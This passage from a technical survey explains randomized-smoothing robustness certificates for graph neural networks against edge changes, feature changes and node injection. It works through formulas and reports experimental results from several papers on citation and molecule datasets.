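| 4 | no certificate |

The same formula gives the price of sampling. If all $n$ votes agree, the lower bound on the vote is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so $1-v$ is close to $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the largest deletion radii are:

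| Unanimous samples | Radius at $p_-=0.4$ | Radius at $p_-=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 51 |

Taking ten times as many samples increases the certified radius by two or three deletions at $p_- = 0.4$ and by ten at $p_- = 0.8$. Raising $p_-$ from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the radius more than taking a thousand times as many samples does, but it also removes most of the graph's edges. At $p_- = 0.8$, a node with six neighbours keeps 1.2 of them on average, and it keeps none in about a quarter of the noisy copies.

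If a node's deletion radius is larger than its number of neighbours, an attacker with that budget could remove all of its edges, so the smoothed model must make the same prediction for the isolated node from its features alone. This is quite possible on citation graphs, where the words of an abstract reveal a good deal about its topic. A very large deletion radius is therefore partly a sign that the prediction does not need the edges.

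### What the experiments found

Bojchevski and colleagues tested the graph convolutional network (GCN), the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP, which first classifies each node from its features and then spreads the results along the edges. They guessed the winning class from 1,000 noisy copies of the graph and used a million more to bound its share of the predictions. They usually used the test that compares the winning class with the runner-up.

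The base models were also trained on noisy graphs, which consistently worked better than training on the clean graph. Averaging over as many as 100 noisy copies per training step brought no gain over using one.

Certifying all of Cora-ML's test nodes with a GCN took less than 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per node. Sampling took up most of that time.

Their published comparison with uniform noise concerns changes to node features, where the same formulas apply because each entry of the feature matrix is also 0 or 1. The table gives the average over nodes of the largest certified number of changes, for a GCN:

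| Noise | Deleted feature entries | Added feature entries |
|---|---|---|
| $p_+=p_-=0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_+=0.01,\ p_-=0.6$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_+=0.01,\ p_-=0.8$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_+=0,\ p_-=0.8$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The uniform probability of 0.1 was the largest that still gave reasonable accuracy. As derived above, deletion-only noise at 0.8 can certify at most three additions, which is consistent with the measured average of 2.14 in the last row.

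Bojchevski and colleagues report in their slides an average deletion radius for edges of 6.47 with separate noise and 1.75 without it. Changes to the graph structure were generally harder to certify than changes to features. Edge noise also lowered accuracy more, and did so steadily, while feature noise lowered it by at most two percentage points in the settings they compared and sometimes improved it. GAT was the most robust model when features changed, and APPNP was the most robust when edges changed. They write that none of the models was "really robust", especially to structural changes.

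Added edges were the hardest case partly because each node has few neighbours. The worked example above suggests that a very small $p_+$ also contributed, because the sampled graphs then hardly ever contain the attacker's edge. Even a model that never changed its answer would get a small addition radius under this noise, so a low certified ratio for additions is weak evidence that the model itself is fragile. Deletion-only noise considerably improved the deletion certificates, which are the useful ones when an attacker may already have added edges to the observed graph.

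*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method as a baseline with $p_+$ large enough to certify many additions, using a GCN, 10,000 samples and $\alpha=0.001$. The test nodes were absent from the training graph, so the model could not have memorized the right answers.

| Graph | Certified accuracy at 20 deletions ($p_+=0$, $p_-=0.8$) | Certified accuracy at 20 additions ($p_+=0.2$, $p_-=0.6$) |
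|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| Cora-ML | 48.8% | 14.0% |
| PubMed | 58.7% | out of memory |

The poor results for additions come from the noise rather than the certificate. At $p_+=0.2$ and $p_-=0.6$, a vote of about 0.978 is enough to certify 20 additions, which is a mild requirement. But the noise gives each Cora-ML node about 560 random neighbours and leaves only two or three real ones. About 85% of edges in the original graph join papers on the same topic, but Lai and colleagues found that only about 17% do in the noisy copies. The baseline's certified accuracy was the same at every budget they tested, as it would be for a model that gives every node the same label. On Citeseer it also equalled the clean accuracy of 14.7%.

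Dense noise also takes more time and memory. Those 10,000 samples took nine and a half minutes on Cora-ML, where a noisy copy of the graph has almost 800,000 edges. On PubMed, a noisy copy would have nearly 39 million edges, and the experiment did not fit in memory.

Small graphs can tolerate a much higher $p_+$. Bojchevski and colleagues used $p_+=0.2$ and $p_-=0.4$ for the molecules in the MUTAG data set, with a graph isomorphism network as the base model, and certified a high proportion of them against both additions and deletions. A molecule with 20 atoms has only 190 pairs of atoms, so this $p_+$ adds fewer than four random neighbours per atom on average, compared with hundreds per node in Cora-ML.

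### Noise that differs between regions of a graph

The noise can also vary between pairs of nodes for reasons other than whether they share an edge. Bojchevski and colleagues used separate probabilities for edges and features when an attacker could change both, and noted that the input can be divided in any other way too. In a molecule, a particular ring of atoms may determine the class while the rest hardly matters. A certificate for $r$ changes anywhere has to cover the case where all $r$ fall on the ring, so it may greatly understate how many changes elsewhere are harmless.

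Osselin, Kenlay and Dong (2023), in *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification*, divide the node pairs into regions chosen in advance. Every pair in region $i$ flips with probability $p_i$, and the certificate has a separate budget $R_i$ for each region. Let $q_i$ be the number of changed pairs in region $i$ at which a noisy graph disagrees with the clean one. The ratio of clean to changed probability is a product of the single-probability formula over the regions, and the clean probability is a product of binomials:

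$$\eta=\prod_i\left(\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\right)^{R_i-2q_i},\qquad \Pr[q_1,q_2,\dots]=\prod_i\binom{R_i}{q_i}p_i^{q_i}(1-p_i)^{R_i-q_i}.$$

The greedy calculation proceeds as before, but the number of groups is now the product of all the $(R_i+1)$. Two regions with budgets of 1 and 45 give only 92 groups, but five regions with budgets of 10 each give 161,051. The groups also need sorting, since several counts determine the ratio. Osselin and colleagues point out that the radii depend only on the votes and the noise levels, so a precomputed table could replace most of this computation.

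The first experiment used artificial graphs in which the structure of a small motif determined the class and a second, randomly wired part was irrelevant. The base classifier was a kernel method rather than a GNN, and it compared graphs by how many nodes have each number of neighbours. It classified every test graph correctly, as did the smoothed classifier with a flip probability of 0.02 in the motif and 0.45 in the random part, using 100,000 samples. Every test graph had a certificate for one change in the motif together with 45 in the random part.

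The random part has only 45 pairs, so this covers every possible rewiring of it. The best uniform noise could certify the whole test set against only one change. A larger uniform noise probability certified some graphs against two changes but no longer certified all of them against one.

The budgets can be combined with little increase in the required vote because each change matters less when the noise is near one half. By the formula, one change in the motif alone requires a vote above 0.990, and allowing 45 more changes in the random part raises this only to about 0.998.

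Osselin and colleagues built these graphs, so they knew which node pairs mattered, but on real data someone has to supply that knowledge. They also applied no noise to pairs that join the motif to the random part, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who adds an edge between the two.

On MUTAG they used the existing bonds as one region and all other pairs as the other, with flip probabilities of 0.04 and 0.2. They say this follows Bojchevski and colleagues, who in fact used a deletion probability of 0.4. The base model, a GNN with one convolution layer, reached 84% accuracy on a test set of about 19 molecules. For combinations of additions and deletions where both methods certified molecules, the region-based one certified at least as many. For five other combinations, only the region-based method certified any molecules, and for two, only the method with separate noise for edges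 and non-edges did.

The two methods treat the clean molecule identically but differ once an attacker has changed it. In the method of Bojchevski and colleagues, a deleted bond becomes an ordinary non-edge and takes the probability $p_+$. In the method of Osselin and colleagues, it keeps the probability of its original region. With their method, the tolerable dissent shrinks by a factor of 4 instead of 4.8 for a single addition, but by 24 instead of 20 for a single deletion, which fits the mixed result.

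The proof also assumes that the defender uses the same fixed regions before and after the attack. In this experiment, a defender who receives only the altered molecule cannot tell which pairs were originally bonds, and so cannot reconstruct the regions. Regions that come from outside the graph, such as a known scaffold of atoms, avoid this problem. For node classification, where the important pairs differ between nodes, the defender can instead adapt the noise to each node being classified.

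## Certifying against added or attacker-controlled nodes

On a social network, creating fake accounts is easier than changing other people's friendships. An attacker who creates them adds nodes to the graph and controls everything about those nodes, but leaves the existing edges alone. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines this node-injection threat model. The attacker may add at most $m$ nodes, each with at most $\tau$ edges and any features.

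Attacks that add nodes can be very small. Lai and colleagues cite one that doubled a model's error rate with one new node and one edge. Attack methods are still improving. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) presents one that needs no access to the model's weights and caused more errors than earlier methods under tight attack budgets.

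### Why counting edges works badly

A certificate for added edges can in principle cover injected nodes. The defender adds $m$ isolated nodes to the graph in advance, which doesn't change a message-passing network's predictions for the other nodes, and then certifies $m\tau$ added edges, where $\tau$ is the maximum number of edges per injected node. But with deletion-only noise, a certificate for additions requires the noise to delete all the new edges more than half the time. Ten injected nodes with five edges each add 50 edges, so the deletion probability must exceed $0.5^{1/50}\approx 0.986$, which leaves about one in 73 of the original edges.

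Attackers who take over existing nodes cause a similar problem. Each node in Cora-ML is a paper with 2,879 binary features, and an attacker who controls it could change all of them. The best feature certificate in the comparison by Bojchevski and colleagues covered fewer than 19 deletions on average, far fewer than the changes an attacker could make to a single node.

In both cases the certificate covers changes scattered anywhere in the graph, but the attacker's changes all belong to a few nodes. The methods below exploit this.

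### Intercepting messages from controlled nodes

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that an attacker-controlled node can influence a target only through messages. The method randomly deletes each edge with probability $p_e$ and masks each node with probability $p_a$, replacing all its features with a fixed vector learned in training. The smoothed classifier takes a majority vote as before.

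Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one message from a controlled node reaches the target. In every noisy copy where none arrives, the base classifier gives the same answer with or without the attack. The attack can therefore change any class's vote share by at most $\Delta$. With a lower bound $\underline v$ on the winner's share and an upper bound $\overline w$ on the runner-up's, the prediction is safe if

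$$\underline v-\Delta>\overline w+\Delta.$$

This makes the certificate grey-box, because $\Delta$ depends on the paths in the graph and the number of layers, but not on the weights.

Take $p_e=0.3$ and $p_a=0.8$. A message from a direct neighbour gets through if the noise leaves the neighbour unmasked and keeps the edge:

$$\Delta_1=(1-p_a)(1-p_e)=0.2\times0.7=0.14.$$

From a node two steps away, the message has to cross two edges, so with a single path

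$$\Delta_2=(1-p_a)(1-p_e)^2=0.2\times0.49=0.098.$$

If there are $s$ separate two-step paths, the message fails only when every path is broken:

$$\Delta_2=(1-p_a)\left[1-\left(1-(1-p_e)^2\right)^s\right].$$

Two paths give 0.148, slightly more than the 0.14 for a direct neighbour with no other route to the target, so distance helps less in a densely connected neighbourhood. If a direct neighbour also has a second route through a shared neighbour, its probability rises to about 0.17. The target's own features need no edge, so if the attacker controls the target, the probability is $1-p_a=0.2$.

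For $m$ controlled nodes, Scholten and colleagues take the $m$ largest of these probabilities and combine them as if the messages were independent:

$$\Delta\le1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-\Delta_i).$$

| Controlled nodes | $\Delta$ for direct neighbours | $\Delta$ for nodes two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.364 | 0.266 |
| 4 | 0.453 | 0.338 |
| 5 | 0.530 | 0.403 |
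| 6 | 0.595 | 0.461 |

The table assumes one path per node. If the vote is 80% to 15%, $\Delta$ must stay below 0.325, which allows two controlled neighbours or three controlled nodes two steps away.

Treating the messages as independent can only overstate the danger, since paths that share an edge fail together. The overstatement is usually small, because a worst-case attacker would choose nodes on separate branches. For two-layer networks, a quarter of Cora-ML's nodes have a neighbourhood without cycles. A recursion gives $\Delta$ exactly for these nodes, but using it improved the certificates only slightly.

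The target's degree matters in two ways. If a paper has one neighbour, the attacker has only one direct position, and every other message must pass through that neighbour. A well-connected paper has more direct positions and usually more paths, but it is also less likely to lose all its honest neighbours to the noise, which can make its vote more decisive.

No certificate is possible once $\Delta$ reaches one half, even if the vote is unanimous. With masking alone, $\Delta=1-p_a^m$, so $p_a=0.85$ allows at most four controlled nodes, and ten would require $p_a$ above 0.933. This limit also explains why the method needs few samples. Extra samples cannot raise it, and an ordinary lead in the vote is enough for a certificate, whereas black-box certificates for large radii require proof that votes for other classes are extremely rare.

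### Which structural changes interception covers

The main theorem assumes a fixed set of edges and an attacker who rewrites the features of up to $m$ nodes after training, so it does not cover structural changes.

Deleting edges also gives a guarantee against added and removed nodes, but only where the defender knows how those nodes connect to the target. The certificate can cover the removal of any $m$ existing nodes from a clean graph. If the graph may already contain injected nodes, it can cover the removal of any $m$ suspected nodes, which proves that the prediction would be the same without them. It cannot cover future injections into a clean graph, because an unknown node could add any number of new paths to the target. It does not cover arbitrary added edges for the same reason. Scholten and colleagues say that an extension to deleted edges is possible but do not pursue it.

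Masking does not help against added or removed nodes, because even a masked node sends a message and changes its neighbours' averages. The factor $1-p_a$ therefore drops out of the formulas, and a direct neighbour reaches the target with probability $1-p_e$. Certifying robustness to the removal of even one such neighbour requires deleting more than half of all edges, which is more than the mild edge noise in the example above deletes.

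### Results for message interception

Scholten and colleagues tested two-layer networks on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed, with test nodes that were absent during training. They used 1,000 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 3,000 to certify it, at $\alpha=0.01$. On Cora-ML, a graph attention network with $p_e=0.31$ and $p_a=0.794$ had a clean accuracy of 79%. This version had an extra connection that passes the target node's own features through unmasked, so its guarantee excludes attacks on the target node.

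For comparison, they converted the black-box feature certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues into nodes by dividing the number of certified changes by the number of features per node. On Cora-ML, even 100 certified changes would amount to only 0.03 of a node. The gain over black-box smoothing is therefore large for this attacker, but the comparison does not cover edge changes.

In one Cora-ML setting, the certificates stopped improving after 2,000 samples. Those samples took 17 seconds and finding the paths took another 8, compared with up to 25 minutes for the black-box method.

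Removing some edges before prediction strengthened the guarantee further, because it left fewer paths to intercept. On Cora-ML, this cut the number of directed edges from 15,962 to 14,606 and clearly raised the certified ratio, with accuracy still at 80%. The proof then assumes that the attacker acts after the edges are removed. The method also ran on a citation graph of 169,343 papers, but clean accuracy there was only 53%.

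### Deleting nodes and edges to cover injection

Node-aware bi-smoothing can start from a clean graph because the threat model limits how many edges each injected node can have. Lai and colleagues delete each edge with probability $p_e$ and, independently, isolate each node with probability $p_n$ by removing all its edges.

An injected node becomes harmless if the noise isolates it. Otherwise, each of its $\tau$ edges must disappear, either directly or because the noise isolates the node at the other end. For $m$ injected nodes, the probability that nothing harmful remains is

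$$\tilde p=\left[p_n+(1-p_n)\left(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n\right)^{\tau}\right]^m.$$

With $p_e=p_n=0.9$ and $\tau=5$, a single injected node becomes harmless with probability 0.995, and ten injected nodes all become harmless with probability 0.952. Edge deletion alone, at the same rate of 0.9, would remove all of their 50 edges with probability $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$.

If an attacked copy without harmful edges votes just like a clean copy, the winner keeps at least $\tilde p\,\underline v$ of the vote. The runner-up gets at most $\tilde p\,\overline w$ plus all the remaining copies. The winner stays ahead if

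$$\tilde p\left(\underline v-\overline w+1\right)>1,$$

which is the published condition. It can hold only if $\tilde p>0.5$.

This guarantee depends on the degree of the injected nodes. As $\tau$ grows, $\tilde p$ falls towards $p_n^m$, so at $p_n=0.9$ the method can certify against at most six nodes with unlimited edges, compared with 141 nodes with five edges each at $p_e=0.9$. An injected edge's distance from the target node has no effect, because the proof counts any surviving injected edge as a successful attack.

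The condition treats the removal of the injected edges as independent of the rest of the noisy copy, but isolating the node at the other end also changes the original graph. This can produce a false certificate. For example, let $p_n=0.6$ and $p_e=0$, and let the attacker link one new node to the target. Then $\tilde p=0.84$, and a vote of 64% to 36% satisfies the condition because $0.84\times1.28\approx1.08$. Suppose the model votes for the winner in every copy that keeps the target's edges, which is 40% of copies, and the winner's other 24% comes from copies that isolate the target. Neither the target nor the injected node is isolated in 16% of copies, and the attack could flip all of those, so the original winner would lose 48% to 52%.

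The interception argument fixes this. At most $1-\tilde p$ of the votes can change, so a lead of more than $2(1-\tilde p)$ is always enough. For ten nodes with five edges each and both probabilities at 0.9, the required lead rises from about 5 to about 10 percentage points. The published certified accuracies may therefore be somewhat too high, although the advantage over edge deletion alone does not depend on this correction.

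### Evasion and poisoning versions

Lai and colleagues certify against evasion by training one network on noisy graphs and then certifying it with 100,000 noisy copies. They certify against poisoning by treating training and prediction as a single function. This means they train a new network on each noisy copy and count its prediction as one vote, so they use only 1,000 copies. Isolated nodes take no part in training, so a disconnected injected node cannot affect the weights.

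The poisoning method has two variants. "Include" still asks each network to classify isolated nodes and uses the same condition as the evasion method. "Exclude" abstains whenever the target is isolated, because networks that never trained on isolated nodes classify them poorly. Its proof needs a further assumption, that the attacker adds no more edges to a node than it already has. To vote, a target of degree $d$ must escape isolation and keep its edge to at least one neighbour that also escapes. This happens with probability

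$$(1-p_n)\left[1-\left(1-(1-p_e)(1-p_n)\right)^{d}\right].$$

At $p_n=0.9$ and $p_e=0.1$, a node with six neighbours votes in only about 43 of 1,000 copies, so predictions for low-degree nodes are based on very few votes.

The experiments used a graph convolutional network with $\alpha=0.01$. Besides edge deletion alone, the poisoning comparison included bagging, which trains each voter on a random sample of nodes and sets no limit on an injected node's edges. The table gives accuracy without an attack and certified accuracy against ten injected nodes with five edges each:

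| Attack and method | Cora-ML, clean | Cora-ML, certified | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, edge deletion only | 80.9% | 0% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Evasion, node and edge deletion | 73.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% | 66.6% |
| Poisoning, edge deletion only | 83.2% | 0% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Poisoning, bagging | 74.4% | 0% | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| Poisoning, "include" | 77.0% | 35.1% | 73.4% | 32.1% |
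| Poisoning, "exclude" | 81.9% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 42.8% |

The noise explains why the evasion figures are so high. On Cora-ML, the certified number of injected nodes averaged about 101 over the test set. Deletion probabilities of 0.9 for both nodes and edges would produce an average of this size, and at that setting only one original edge in a thousand survives. The target is isolated in at least 90% of copies, so the vote depends almost entirely on the target's own features. Gosch and colleagues call a structural certificate trivial if its certified accuracy is below that of a network that ignores edges. Lai and colleagues show only settings whose clean accuracy exceeds this baseline, but the useful gain is only the margin over the baseline, not the full 72.9%.

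The poisoning figures also need care because each is the best over several noise settings. In one fixed setting ($p_e=0.1$, $p_n=0.9$), the "exclude" variant had a clean accuracy of 78.4% on Cora-ML, with 53.3% certified against ten injected nodes and 2.1% against fifty. An actual attack with fifty nodes reduced its accuracy only to 76.2%, but this was no better than an undefended network, which fell from 81.6% to 76.4% under the same attack.

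Lai and colleagues say the approach's main drawback is computing time, and the poisoning version requires 1,000 training runs. Voting over fixed partitions of the nodes avoids random sampling. Joint certificates for many predictions can also strengthen the guarantee, since the attacker has to use the same injected nodes against every target.

### Adding noise to a random subset of nodes

Masking protects against any change to a node's features, which is more than necessary if the attacker can alter only some of them. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) covers an attacker who controls at most $m$ nodes and makes at most $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions among their binary features. To add noise, the method selects each node with probability $p$, then randomly flips features at the selected nodes only. An extra column in the feature matrix marks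 the selected nodes.

All $m$ controlled nodes are among the selected ones with probability $q=p^m$. If even one is not, its features appear without noise, and the copy shows immediately whether it came from the clean or the attacked graph. The worst classifier can therefore place $1-q$ of its vote on clean copies that never occur after the attack. The remaining vote goes through the existing certificate for feature noise. If $\rho(v)$ is that certificate's lower bound for a clean vote of $v$, the new condition is

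$$q\,\rho\!\left(\frac{\underline v-(1-q)}{q}\right)>\frac12.$$

With one controlled node, a selection probability of 0.81 and a vote of 0.95, the existing certificate receives a vote of $(0.95-0.19)/0.81\approx0.938$ and must return more than $0.5/0.81\approx0.617$. If the noise deletes each feature of a selected node with probability 0.95, the prediction is certified against an attacker who deletes up to 35 of the controlled node's features.

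Ordinary noise that deletes 80% of features at every node certifies only 10 deletions at the same vote, compared with 35 for the hierarchical method. The two kinds of noise leave similar amounts of information, with 20% of all features surviving ordinary noise and about 23% surviving hierarchical noise. The hierarchical method certifies more deletions because it concentrates its noise, but all 35 must be at one node, whereas the 10 may be anywhere.

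The experiments covered only feature changes. Scholten and colleagues write that the framework could "in principle" include noise on the graph structure, but they do not implement it. Edges would complicate the division into nodes, because an undirected edge belongs to two rows of the adjacency matrix, so an attacker who changes the edges of one controlled node also alters its neighbours' rows. The theorem counts controlled nodes regardless of their distance or degree. Like masking, it can certify against only a limited number of nodes, because $p^m$ must exceed one half, which at $p=0.81$ allows at most three.

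On Cora-ML, the attacker's budget ranged from one node with five added features to three nodes with 70 deleted features. Scholten and colleagues used 1,000 copies to guess the winning class and 10,000 to certify it, and tried 1,000 random noise settings for each method. Hierarchical smoothing gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than ordinary feature noise or masking, especially when the attacker controlled few nodes but changed many features. When the attacker may control every node, hierarchical smoothing reduces to ordinary smoothing and has no advantage. Each setting involved five models and took an average of 1.6 hours with hierarchical smoothing, 1.5 hours with ordinary noise and 0.92 hours with masking.

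## Certifying many predictions against one attack

A certificate for a single node covers every graph the attacker may produce, including the worst one for that node. Adding up such certificates over many nodes overstates the attacker's power, because it allows a different changed graph for each node, whereas a real attacker must use one graph against all the targets.

Suppose papers a, b and c all cite one another and have scores of 3, 3 and −5. A one-layer model averages each paper's score with those of its neighbours and predicts biology if the result is positive. The attacker may delete one edge:

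| Deleted edge | Result for a | Result for b | Result for c | Predictions that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | none |
| a–b | −1 | −1 | 0.33 | a and b |
| a–c | 3 | 0.33 | −1 | c |
| b–c | 0.33 | 3 | −1 | c |

Each of the three predictions flips under some deletion, so certifying each node separately guarantees none of them. But no single deletion flips all three, so at least one prediction survives whichever deletion the attacker chooses. A collective certificate proves a lower bound like this on the number of predictions that survive any one attack.

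### Combining certificates through receptive fields

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) gave the first method for certifying many predictions against a single attack. The method takes existing per-node certificates as inputs, such as those from smoothing with separate noise for edges and non-edges, and bounds how many of the predictions the attack can change.

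Requiring the attacker to use one graph for all predictions is not enough, because an ordinary certificate gives the number of changes a prediction can withstand without accounting for where they are. If a thousand predictions each have a certified radius of four, the certificates alone cannot rule out that the same five deletions change all of them.

Each prediction depends only on part of the graph, called its receptive field. In a network with $k$ layers, the receptive field reaches at most $k$ steps from the node. Suppose an attacker deletes ten edges, three of them inside the receptive field of node $n$. The other seven deletions do not affect the prediction for $n$, so a certificate for three deletions is sufficient.

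For deletions, let $R_n$ be the edges in the receptive field of node $n$, $r_n$ its certified radius, $T$ the set of target nodes and $B$ the global budget. The number of predictions that the attack might break is at most the solution of an integer program:

$$\max_{b,t}\sum_{n\in T}t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{e\in R_n}b_e\ge(r_n+1)\,t_n\ \text{ for all } n\in T,\qquad\sum_e b_e\le B,\qquad b_e,t_n\in\{0,1\}.$$

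Here $b_e=1$ means that the attacker deletes edge $e$, and $t_n$ can be 1 only if the number of deletions inside $R_n$ exceeds the radius. Subtracting the program's maximum from $|T|$ gives the minimum number of predictions guaranteed to survive. In the example with three papers, every radius is zero and every edge lies in two receptive fields, so one deletion breaks at most two predictions. The program therefore guarantees, without using the scores, that at least one survives.

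Integer programs can take exponentially long to solve, so the practical version lets $b_e$ and $t_n$ take any value between 0 and 1. This can only raise the maximum, so the guarantee remains valid but may be weaker. If the three papers each had a radius of one and the attacker deleted two edges, only the prediction for the paper that lost both could change. The relaxed program also counts each of the other two predictions as half changed, for a total of two instead of one.

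The gain can be large. Take 1,000 target nodes with a radius of four each, and suppose that no edge lies in more than 20 of their receptive fields. Then $B$ deletions land in receptive fields at most $20B$ times in total. Each broken prediction needs five of these, so at most $4B$ can break:

| Deleted edges | Certified node by node | Certified by this count |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 984 |
| 5 | 0 | 980 |
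| 100 | 0 | 600 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows that counting fractions loosens the bound. No node can break after only four deletions, but the relaxed count still allows for 16 losses. The gain also depends on small receptive fields. If every edge lay in all 1,000 of them, five deletions could exceed the limit of every certificate, just as in the node-by-node count.

On Citeseer, *Collective Robustness Certificates* raised the average number of certifiable changes from 7 to 351. The method also covers deleted edges, but this widely quoted result is for deleted node features. The figure is averaged over the curve of surviving predictions for the whole graph, so it does not mean that a typical node can withstand 351 changes to its own surroundings.

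The advantage disappears when the attacker can add edges. A new edge far from node $n$ can affect the prediction for $n$ if a second new edge connects $n$ to that region, so every receptive field includes every pair of nodes. Noise that adds random edges has the same effect on a smoothed classifier, even when the attacker can only delete edges.

### Noise that depends on the prediction

Some models have no small receptive field. APPNP, for example, spreads its predictions through the whole graph, although nearby nodes usually have the most influence. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) call such models softly local and smooth each prediction with its own noise pattern, using less noise where the input matters most to that prediction and more elsewhere.

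The experiments on graphs divide the nodes into five clusters. To classify the nodes in one cluster, the method keeps most of the information in that cluster and deletes more features in clusters with few connections to it. Predictions for nodes in the same cluster use the same noisy copies of the graph, because sampling separately for every node would take too much computation.

Each prediction then has a certificate in which changes carry different weights. If $x$ is the original input and $\tilde x$ the changed one, prediction $n$ is safe as long as

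$$\sum_d w_d^{(n)}\,|\tilde x_d-x_d|<\eta^{(n)}.$$

The weight $w_d^{(n)}$ is small where the noise is heavy, and $\eta^{(n)}$ measures how stable the prediction is overall. These inequalities replace the receptive-field constraints in the program above. If two predictions are sensitive to different regions, the attacker has to divide the budget between those regions to change both.

The usual greedy calculation becomes too slow with many noise levels, so Schuchardt and colleagues developed a cheaper certificate based on the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the predicted class's score over the noisy copies. For a deleted feature it gives

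$$w=\ln\left(\frac{p_+^2}{1-p_-}+\frac{(1-p_+)^2}{p_-}\right),\qquad \eta=\ln\left(1+\frac{(\mu-\frac12)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $p_+=0.01$, a deletion has a weight of 0.268 where $p_-=0.75$ and 0.033 where $p_-=0.95$. A prediction with a mean score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has $\eta=2.83$, so it can withstand 10 deletions in its own cluster or 85 in the most distant one. By the same calculation, it can withstand only 1 added feature in its own cluster or 18 in the most distant one.

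For feature deletions with APPNP on Citeseer, localised smoothing achieved up to three times the average certified radius of uniform smoothing, and its most accurate model was about seven percentage points more accurate. Part of this gain came from the new per-node certificate, which beat the older one even with uniform noise. On Cora-ML the average radius rose by at least 50%, but accuracy was 8.6 points lower. A milder setting increased the radius by 20% and reduced accuracy by 2.8 points. Sampling for the Citeseer experiment took about 17 minutes, and each linear program took 11 seconds.

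Localised smoothing helps only if the noise pattern matches the parts of the input the model uses. A six-layer graph convolutional network, whose receptive fields cover most or all of Citeseer, still gained at least 50% in radius for deletions, but some uniformly smoothed models did better for additions. The method must also divide its samples among the noise patterns. In image segmentation tests with 15 patterns, most of its advantage disappeared when uniform smoothing used the same total number of samples.

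None of these graph experiments changed any edges. The inequality holds for any binary input, so it could in principle cover an adjacency matrix. But the method derives its clusters from the graph's edges, so an attacker who changes edges could also change the noise pattern. A version for edge changes would need clusters that stay fixed under attack.

### A collective certificate against injected nodes

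Injected nodes create new paths, so a program with fixed receptive fields does not cover these paths. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the attacker's new edges variables in the program. It keeps the smoothed classifier and the evasion threat model of node-aware bi-smoothing. The attacker can inject at most $m$ nodes with up to $\tau$ edges each, and the smoothing deletes edges with probability $p_e$ and nodes with probability $p_n$.

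Let $s=(1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. A message from an injected node survives a path of $i$ steps with probability $s^i$. If the attack creates $N_1$ direct links to target $v$ and $N_2$ two-step paths, the probability that any injected message arrives is at most

$$\Delta_v=1-(1-s)^{N_1}(1-s^2)^{N_2}.$$

As with message interception, the prediction is safe if the winner's lead $c_v$ exceeds $2\Delta_v$. Taking logarithms turns this into a budget, so that an attack can break $v$ only if

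$$N_1\ln\frac{1}{1-s}+N_2\ln\frac{1}{1-s^2}\ \ge\ \ln\frac{1}{1-c_v/2}.$$

With $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$, $s$ is 0.02, so an attacker using only direct links needs 35 of them to break a unanimous prediction. An attacker with 140 nodes and four edges per node has 560 links, enough to break 16 such predictions.

The program is hard to solve because a two-step path can pass through a second injected node, and counting such paths means multiplying two unknowns. A standard relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, which adds about $m^2|T|$ variables for $m$ injected nodes and $|T|$ targets. Lai and colleagues first add up each injected node's links to other injected nodes, which reduces the number to about $m|T|$. For 140 injected nodes and 100 targets, that is 14,000 variables instead of 1.96 million.

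The smaller program is also tighter. On Cora-ML with $p_e=0.7$, $p_n=0.9$ and 140 injected nodes, it certified 56.4% of the targets, compared with 17.8% for the standard relaxation. With 160 injected nodes it took under 90 seconds, while the standard relaxation took about 1,000.

The next table gives the certified ratio for 100 correctly classified targets, averaged over five random selections. Injected nodes had up to six edges on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer.

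| Graph and noise ($p_e$, $p_n$) | Method | 20 injected nodes | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (0.9, 0.8) | node by node | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cora-ML (0.9, 0.8) | collective | 95.0% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| Cora-ML (0.9, 0.9) | node by node | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cora-ML (0.9, 0.9) | collective | 97.8% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Citeseer (0.8, 0.7) | node by node | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
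| Citeseer (0.8, 0.7) | collective | 89.4% | 75.6% | 53.4% | 36.0% |
| Citeseer (0.9, 0.8) | node by node | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Citeseer (0.9, 0.8) | collective | 97.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 81.2% |

The 81.2% in the last row is the paper's headline result. The attack in that row enlarges Citeseer by 6.6%, slightly more than the 5% stated in the abstract.

At small budgets the collective method does worse, again because of the relaxation. Twenty injected nodes can give any one target at most 20 direct links, well short of 35, but the program still counts fractions of predictions as broken. Users can compute both certificates from the same noisy copies and keep the larger number.

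The certified percentage also depends on the number of targets. The 16 predictions in the example above are 16% of 100 targets but about 1% of the 1,510 test nodes on Citeseer. When Lai and colleagues made every test node a target, certified accuracy fell only slightly as the budget grew, and the program took under three minutes with 140 injected nodes.

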